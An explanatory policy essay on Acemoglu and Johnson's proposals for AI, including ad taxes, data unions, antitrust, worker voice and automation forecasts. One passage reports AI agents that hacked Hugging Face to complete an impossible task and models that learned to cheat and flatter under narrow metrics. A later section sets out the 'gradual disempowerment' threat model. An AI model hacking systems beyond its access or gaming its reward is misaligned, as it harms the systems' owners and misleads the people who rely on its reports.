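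Maryland appealed in September, as MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026) reports. The ruling does not bind other states. Illinois, Utah and Washington have passed similar laws, and TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026) reports that Utah and Washington already face lawsuits.

Acemoglu and Johnson's proposal would avoid most of these problems, because Congress can override the Internet Tax Freedom Act and a flat rate on American revenue does not depend on sales abroad. The Maryland court also suggested that a state might be able to tax all advertising alike. Such a tax would still favor subscriptions, but it would apply to local newspapers and radio stations as well as Facebook.

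Maryland also tried to stop companies from adding the tax to their customers' bills. According to Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?*, a federal appeals court found in 2025 that this ban violated free speech because it restricted what companies could tell customers about their prices.

Other countries risk American retaliation if they tax digital services. Canada planned a 3 percent digital services tax but withdrew it after President Trump broke off trade talks over it in 2025, and repealed it in March 2026. In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on any country that imposes such a tax (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). Acemoglu and Johnson had expected other democracies to join an American tax willingly, but the American government is instead using its power to protect technology companies from foreign taxes.

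### Advertising reaches AI assistants

Acemoglu and Johnson wrote their proposal mainly about social media and search, but AI assistants now carry ads too. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a study of how AI platforms combine ads and subscriptions, cites OpenAI's guide to ads in ChatGPT and Google's guide to ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models how such a service chooses whether to show an ad with each question. An ad brings in money now, but it can also affect whether the user comes back and eventually subscribes.

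The proposed tax on advertising would apply to an AI assistant once its owner's ad revenue passed $500 million. Many AI companies already sell subscriptions, so they could give up ads more easily than Facebook could. That makes the tax more useful now than it would be once they depend on ad revenue. Ads in assistants may also pose a greater risk to naive users, since people ask assistants for advice and may not easily separate the advice from the ads.

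### Why owning your data may not help

Acemoglu and Johnson also want people to have rights over the data companies collect. One version treats data as property, so a company has to ask for it and pay. People could then sell their data, alone or through a group.

Acemoglu's research shows why it can fail when people sell their data individually. In "Too Much Data" (2022), Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar study data externalities, where one person's data reveals information about others. If your friends share their location, shopping and political views with a platform, it can guess a lot about yours.

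Suppose Ann and Bob each value their privacy at $10, but each person's data reveals 80 percent of what a platform wants to know about the other. If Ann expects Bob to sell his data, she will lose $8 of privacy whatever she does, so she will sell her own data for the remaining $2. Bob reasons the same way, so the platform pays them $4 in total for data while causing them $20 of harm.

The problem remains even if Ann doesn't assume that Bob will sell. The platform can offer her the full $10, and once it has her data, Bob has only $2 left to protect. The platform now pays $12 for the same $20 of harm. If the data is worth $15 to the platform, the deal goes ahead and leaves everyone together $5 worse off, even though Ann and Bob had full property rights and sold voluntarily.

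If Ann and Bob bargained together, they would refuse anything under $20, and the platform would not buy. Acemoglu and Johnson use this reasoning in *Power and Progress* to propose data unions. But such a union has to include nearly everyone whose data overlaps. If Ann joins and Bob doesn't, the platform can still learn 80 percent of what it wanted to know about Ann by buying Bob's data. So a data union would probably need the law to make its terms binding on outsiders, or to limit what companies may infer about people who refuse to sell their data.

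"Too Much Data" (2022) also proposes that a trusted intermediary remove the parts of shared data that reveal information about people who chose not to share. It finds that competition between platforms does not fix the low price of data and can make the problem worse.

### Payment for training data

AI adds a second problem, the expertise theft that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want the law to prevent. When a company trains AI on people's work, it harms their income rather than their privacy, but each person has little bargaining power for a similar reason. A developer that wants its AI to imitate illustrators can train it on the work of thousands, so one illustrator's refusal makes almost no difference.

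The largest payment so far came from a class action by authors, which Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. No single author could have won that much from the company. But the settlement concerned pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded, and it did not establish a right to be paid for training. Judge William Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The same month, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, though he wrote that training without permission would often be illegal if authors could show that it damaged the market for their work.

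Some companies pay for licenses, but the money goes to whoever controls the archive. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts, which users had written for free.

Copyright helps most workers even less, because it protects particular words and images but not know-how. In "Generative AI at Work" (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents at a large business-software company. The agents' AI assistant learned from past conversations what the best agents did differently and passed those habits on to the others. Novices became about a third more productive, while the best agents gained very little. The best agents had supplied much of the assistant's expertise but received no extra pay for it.

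A new right could cover such cases, but it would be hard to design. The assistant helped hundreds of less experienced workers, and the company might never have built it if every agent could have vetoed the use of past conversations. Collective bargaining over how employers use such recordings and share the gains looks more workable than giving each worker a right to sell them.

### What breaking companies up can change

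Acemoglu and Johnson support using antitrust against companies with too much power, but they warn in their 2024 article that if the government split Meta into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and all three kept the same business model, their effects on mental health, misinformation and extremism would be similar. The three companies might even compete harder for attention.

Acemoglu and Johnson still want to curb dominant firms, because a few companies that control search, recommendations and advertising can buy or block rivals with different ideas. Smaller companies also have less money to spend on lobbying. Antitrust and the advertising tax might therefore complement each other, since antitrust can weaken the companies' influence over politics and the direction of research, while the tax changes what they want to build.

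American courts have been reluctant to break these companies up. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not shown that Meta still held a monopoly, because the company now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The agency appealed in January 2026. Romer had warned that activists could spend five to ten years in court while the companies kept growing, and then lose.

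The government did better against Google. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he barred Google from making exclusive deals to promote its search engine or its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. He refused to make Google sell the Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had become new competitors. Both sides appealed. In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google held illegal monopolies in the technology that websites use to sell advertising space, and the Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its ad exchange.

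In advertising, the two remedies, a breakup and a tax, could work against each other. More competition between ad exchanges should make online advertising cheaper, which would help websites and advertisers. But Acemoglu and Johnson describe advertising as an arms race that becomes more wasteful as it gets cheaper. If they are right, a breakup without a tax could strengthen the business model they want to replace.

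### Do open models already limit concentration?

Some people in the industry argue that AI is less concentrated than these cases suggest, because anyone can download and run an open model. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2024 essay that open models would keep power from gathering in a few companies. The argument became stronger in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's on several tests and let anyone use and modify it for free.

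Open models do weaken leading AI companies' power over who can use AI and at what price. A hospital or a union can adapt one without asking permission, and a company that raises its prices too far will lose customers to free alternatives. Open models also help reduce the path dependence that Acemoglu and Johnson worry about, since a start-up with an unusual idea for helping workers does not have to build it on a large company's system.

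But David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters" (2024) that open models leave most of the industry's power in place. The largest companies still own much of the computing capacity, and their phones, browsers and office software reach billions of people. Openness also depends on developers' willingness to keep releasing their models. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

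Open models limit what AI developers can charge and how much they control who builds AI tools, so the case for breaking up those developers is weaker where good open models exist. Open models have much less effect on the direction of technology, because an employer can use a free model to replace its staff as easily as to train them, and a platform can use one to target ads.

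## Who would impose the remedies, and would they be enough?

Acemoglu and Johnson want workers to have a say in whether their employer uses AI to train them or to replace them. They call this worker voice, and it can work through unions or works councils (committees that employees elect). Bargaining over pay alone can encourage automation, but workers who help choose a new system can ask for one that gives them new tasks. They also often know better than managers where a machine will fail.

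### What worker voice has achieved

Germany requires many companies to reserve seats for workers on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining measured the effect of this requirement in "Labor in the Boardroom" (2021). A reform in August 1994 ended the requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but existing ones had to keep giving workers a third of the seats. The economists could therefore compare corporations founded shortly before and shortly after the reform. They also looked at limited liability companies of the same ages, which the reform did not affect, to rule out other changes that year as the explanation for any differences.

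Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker directors built up more capital, although opponents of board seats for workers expect owners to invest less because workers will take some of the returns. These companies also outsourced less and shifted somewhat toward skilled staff. But they did not pay better, and the share of income that went to capital rose.

Worker directors do not seem to stop companies from modernizing, but they also did not win workers the larger share that Acemoglu and Johnson want. One reason may be that shareholders can outvote a third of the board. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found similarly small effects in Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Neither study separates machines that replaced workers from machines that gave them new tasks, so the central claim about worker voice remains untested.

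German works councils have more power over a narrower subject. An employer needs the council's consent before installing technology that can monitor staff, and since 2021 the council has been able to bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense.

Hollywood's writers won rules on AI by striking for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios could not use AI output to reduce a writer's credit or pay, could not make writers use AI, and had to tell writers when material they gave them came from AI. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts, and the contract did not stop studios from hiring fewer writers.

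The writers could win these terms because their union covers nearly everyone who writes for the major studios. Few other American workers are in that position. About 10 percent of employees belonged to a union in 2025, half the share in 1983, and only about 6 percent did in private companies, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most workers would need a change in the law before they could bargain over AI.

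### Keeping the state in check

The remedies would give the government more power, and AI also gives it new ways to watch people. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues used Chinese records of protests and police purchases and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software, including for private customers. In this case the state and the companies strengthened each other, and society became less able to resist either.

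Democracies have started to limit surveillance, but they restrain employers more firmly than themselves. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but it exempts military and national security uses. In the United States, government agencies can buy location data from brokers without the warrant they would otherwise need. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate did not take it up. Because the police can buy data that companies collect for advertising, stricter rules on data collection would restrain both companies and the police.

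Surveillance limits protect people's ability to organize, but people also need ways to influence decisions. Acemoglu and Johnson point to Taiwan, where civic programmers and officials set up a process called vTaiwan after the protests of 2014. Its best-known tool, Polis, lets people post short statements and vote on other people's statements, but not reply to them. The software groups participants by how they vote and highlights statements that win support across the groups. In 2015, Polis helped taxi drivers, Uber's supporters and officials find points of agreement on insurance and licensing, and the government used the results in its new rules.

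Taiwan later used a similar approach to regulate the platforms themselves. In 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people about fraudulent online ads, and about 450 citizens then discussed remedies in small online groups. That summer the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify who pays for ads. This is encouraging evidence that ordinary people can help write technology policy. But officials chose the question and could have ignored the answer. A Shackled Leviathan needs a society that can stop the state as well as advise it.

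### Should AI's direction be left to experts?

Acemoglu thinks the public should decide where AI is going, and he disagrees with Gans about how far to restrict it. Their argument began with Acemoglu's (2026) essay about recent security breaches, republished as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*. The essay discusses OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task they could not otherwise complete. One agent's reasoning log included "task impossible, peers doing it."

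Many safety researchers see such breaches as early signs of a powerful AI that people cannot control. Acemoglu blames how the models are trained. Companies reward models for high scores on narrow measures, such as completed tasks or users' approval, and the models learn to cheat and flatter. He suspects that retraining an entire model for each new skill also distorts its other behavior, though he admits nobody can be sure. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and wants companies to use measures that are harder to game and to confine models to defined areas, such as legal work.

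In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Gans replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, which is what safety researchers have long feared. He also objects that what he calls "walls" on use would leave experiments to a few organizations. He argues that few people would have AI if governments had taken that approach from the start. He would rather deal with harm after it appears, as societies do with people, who also have distortions.

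Gans is right that confining AI would favor established companies, which can afford to prove that their products are safe. His comparison with people is less convincing. Societies license surgeons and pilots before letting them work, rather than relying only on punishment afterwards. And a flaw in a model with millions of users affects far more people than one person's bad judgment.

The exchange then turns to technocracy, or rule by experts. Acemoglu argues that if AI will change every part of life, as its developers say, then democratic institutions should decide its direction. He is unconvinced by many of the usual arguments for leaving it to experts: that politics is too polarized, that the subject is too hard for most citizens, that competition will discipline the companies, and that their leaders are well-meaning. He thinks big decisions can sometimes bring a divided society together.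 Gans partly agrees about the problem, since he accepts that people inside the laboratories build their own preferences into AI that everyone else uses.

But Acemoglu's own proposals also need experts to decide such things as where legal work ends or whether a measure is easy to game. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he does not want a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker. He also conceded that his new book should have said more about how to use expertise without creating an insular technocracy. A workable division would have voters and legislatures set the aims and experts apply them, with citizens able to challenge the results. Acemoglu has not yet described the institutions that would do this.

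### Can weak groups win their own remedies?

Acemoglu and Johnson propose their remedies because unions are weak and rich companies have too much influence over legislatures. Yet workers would have to win these remedies and legislatures would have to enact them, so the program looks circular.

In *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026), Acemoglu tries to describe a coalition that could impose the remedies. He argues that liberals became the establishment and stopped keeping their promise of shared prosperity. ProMarket's review highlights the book's claim that college graduates gained political power while living further apart from everyone else. Acemoglu proposes a "working-class liberalism" that, in his description quoted by MIT News, includes shared prosperity, a return of less-educated workers to politics, and more local self-government. By working class he means anyone who lives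 mainly on income from a job. He told Cowen that the older social democracy relied too heavily on unions and industrial workers to serve as a model now.

That definition covers most of the population, but a nurse, a programmer and a truck driver may want different things from AI. They also do not belong to one organization that could strike or bargain for them. In *工人阶级自由主义* ("Working-Class Liberalism"), a review in the Chinese magazine *Dushu*, Wang Yilin (2026) argues that workers won their past gains through struggle and bargaining power, that they have been losing this power since the 1980s, and that democratic discussion cannot replace it.

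Critics on the left make a related complaint even when they like Acemoglu's aims. In Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), the Spanish economist Alberto Garzón defends him against attack, but a caption calls his proposals "all too vague". Gerard Di Trolio, in Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), asks whose power institutions entrench and whether people can remake them, and wants a fuller account of how workers organize. Several of Acemoglu's policies come with tax rates and thresholds, so the charge of vagueness is fair only about the politics. He says much less about who would organize the coalition and what it could threaten to do.

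*Power and Progress* answers the circularity objection with historical cases in which people organized outside institutions before changing them. British workers built a movement before most of them could vote. American farmers' associations and journalists such as Ida Tarbell turned the public against the industrial trusts while state legislatures, many of them under business influence, still chose U.S. senators.

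The growth of American unions supports this answer. About 12 percent of nonfarm workers belonged to a union in 1930, not much more than today's share, and about 35 percent did by 1945. Those years included the Depression, a wave of strikes, a 1935 law that protected the right to organize, and a war that made labor scarce. Congress acted while unions were still weak, and each step made the next one easier, much as the Red Queen effect would predict.

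The history is less reassuring about how quickly reform comes. The voting reform of 1867 came nearly half a century after the Manchester demonstration of 1819, far too late for the handloom weavers. The earlier movements also had leverage because employers needed workers to run their factories, an advantage that AI may remove.

Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in his essays "AI and Leviathan" (2023) that companies and individuals will adopt AI faster than government agencies can. People could then file more lawsuits, find more loopholes and build more private alternatives than officials can handle, until the state loses control of things it used to govern. In the terms of the corridor, Acemoglu mostly fears a despotic state and dominant companies, while Hammond fears an absent state. If Hammond is right, a digital advertising tax could pass and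 still fail because the tax office cannot keep up with the companies' software. His argument strengthens the case for hiring AI specialists into government and makes limits on what they may do with citizens' data more urgent.

### How much work will AI take over?

Most of the program assumes that employers will keep needing people. Acemoglu told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that in every society he knows of with lasting shared prosperity, that prosperity rested on growing wages and employment. His forecast gives him reason to think this can continue. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu expects companies to profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term. He puts the total productivity gain over a decade at about 0.55 percent, and the GDP gain at 1 to 1.5 percent.

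The 5 percent comes from a calculation in his paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024). One study suggested that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks. Another, on computer vision, suggested that automation would be cost-effective in about 23 percent of such cases. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of tasks. Two experiments with AI assistants, one of them the customer-support study, suggested savings of 27 percent on labor, or about 15 percent of total costs. Since 4.6 percent of tasks become 15 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.7 percent. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.55 percent because some of the remaining tasks will be harder to automate.

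The method is reasonable, but the result depends on inputs from the early years of language models. If automation were cost-effective in 80 percent of the affected tasks instead of 23 percent, the same calculation would show AI automating 16 percent of all tasks and raising productivity by about 2.4 percent. The gain would be larger if AI could affect more than a fifth of tasks.

In August 2026 *The Economist* published a long attack on Acemoglu, calling him "oddly unconvincing". Garzón reports that it found his arguments about AI too pessimistic to be credible. Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) describes the wide debate that followed. Much of the attack concerned his earlier research on why some countries are rich, which has little bearing on AI. However, *I can't help it, the road just rolls out behind me*, a blog post about the dispute, quotes a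 relevant passage in which *The Economist* repeated Cowen's complaint that in Acemoglu's work institutions change only because of other institutions. This is close to the circularity objection.

In July 2026 Acemoglu told Cowen that he would raise his estimates, "but not radically", because models had improved faster than he expected but useful applications had developed slowly. That month he repeated in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026) that AI would replace less than 5 percent of work within ten years. He compares AI with speech recognition, which reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997 but did little for consumers over the next two decades.

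In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), the evaluator METR gives reason to expect faster change. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025, now reaches up to 27 hours, and doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a tester can check.

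Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer the best defense of a forecast of slower change in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will determine how quickly it has effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. For example, a hospital cannot entrust a patient's care to a model just because it can write a medical program.

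METR measures what AI can do, while Acemoglu tries to predict what companies will find profitable, so rapid gains in capability do not directly refute him. But capability and profitability are connected. Acemoglu told Cowen that AI agents might build the missing applications within two or three years, which would be "a game-changer". Given how much models have improved since he chose his inputs, his estimate of 5 percent over a decade now looks too low, though nobody knows by how much. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts of AI's addition to annual growth ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent.

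Tawil argues in *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) that governments should start acting before they know which view of AI and work is right. That is sensible, but the choice of remedy still depends on how many tasks AI is expected to take over. If it takes over 5 percent, governments have time to redirect it, and helping displaced workers matters more than restructuring the economy. If it takes over a third, steering it toward new tasks could decide whether most people gain. If it takes over nearly all of them, there may be few new tasks that AI cannot also do.

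### If states and companies stop needing workers

Jan Kulveit and colleagues examine that last possibility in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need employees and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats its people too badly loses revenue, and its police may refuse orders. As AI replaces people in each of these roles, leaders lose a practical reason to listen to them.

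This can happen without anyone seizing power or AI rebelling, through steps that may each look reasonable to the people who take them. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI decide, and a government that restrains its companies may fall behind a rival country. Companies with growing profits can also press for looser laws that let them automate further.

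Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. This dependence on wages creates a conflict within Acemoglu's program. Taxing labor less and capital more would encourage companies to keep workers, but it would also make the government less dependent on workers' earnings. While labor remains valuable, the first effect probably matters more. If wages collapsed, the government would have to tax capital anyway, and would then need the companies more than the workers.

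One weakness of the argument is that people would still have votes, and legislatures control the police and the courts. Retired people, for example, do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners live among workers and share a political system with them, and that no country has tested what happens when almost everyone is economically unnecessary. Votes alone might be enough to preserve people's influence, but they would have to do so without the leverage people now get from strikes and from paying taxes.

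If machines did almost every job better and more cheaply than people, the subsidies for pro-worker AI and equal taxes on labor and machines that Acemoglu and Johnson propose would achieve little. Strikes would lose their force. Employees would still have a legal right to seats on company boards, but at a company with 50 employees and a million AI agents, those seats would represent very few people.

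Limits on surveillance would still be useful, because people would need to organize as citizens even if they could no longer organize as workers. Antitrust would still matter, since several rival companies would find it harder to dominate a government than one would. Data rights could survive if companies still wanted information about people. The advertising tax is less certain, because advertisers pay to reach people with money to spend, and without wages that money would have to come from somewhere else.

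It could come from a public share in the companies' profits. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend's funding to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Residents could not protect the payment even though they had votes and a long-standing program. Norway has done better with its oil wealth, and it already had a strong democracy and powerful unions when the oil was found in 1969. If AI is going to make most labor unnecessary, workers would be wise to secure their rights and a share of the profits while employers still need them.
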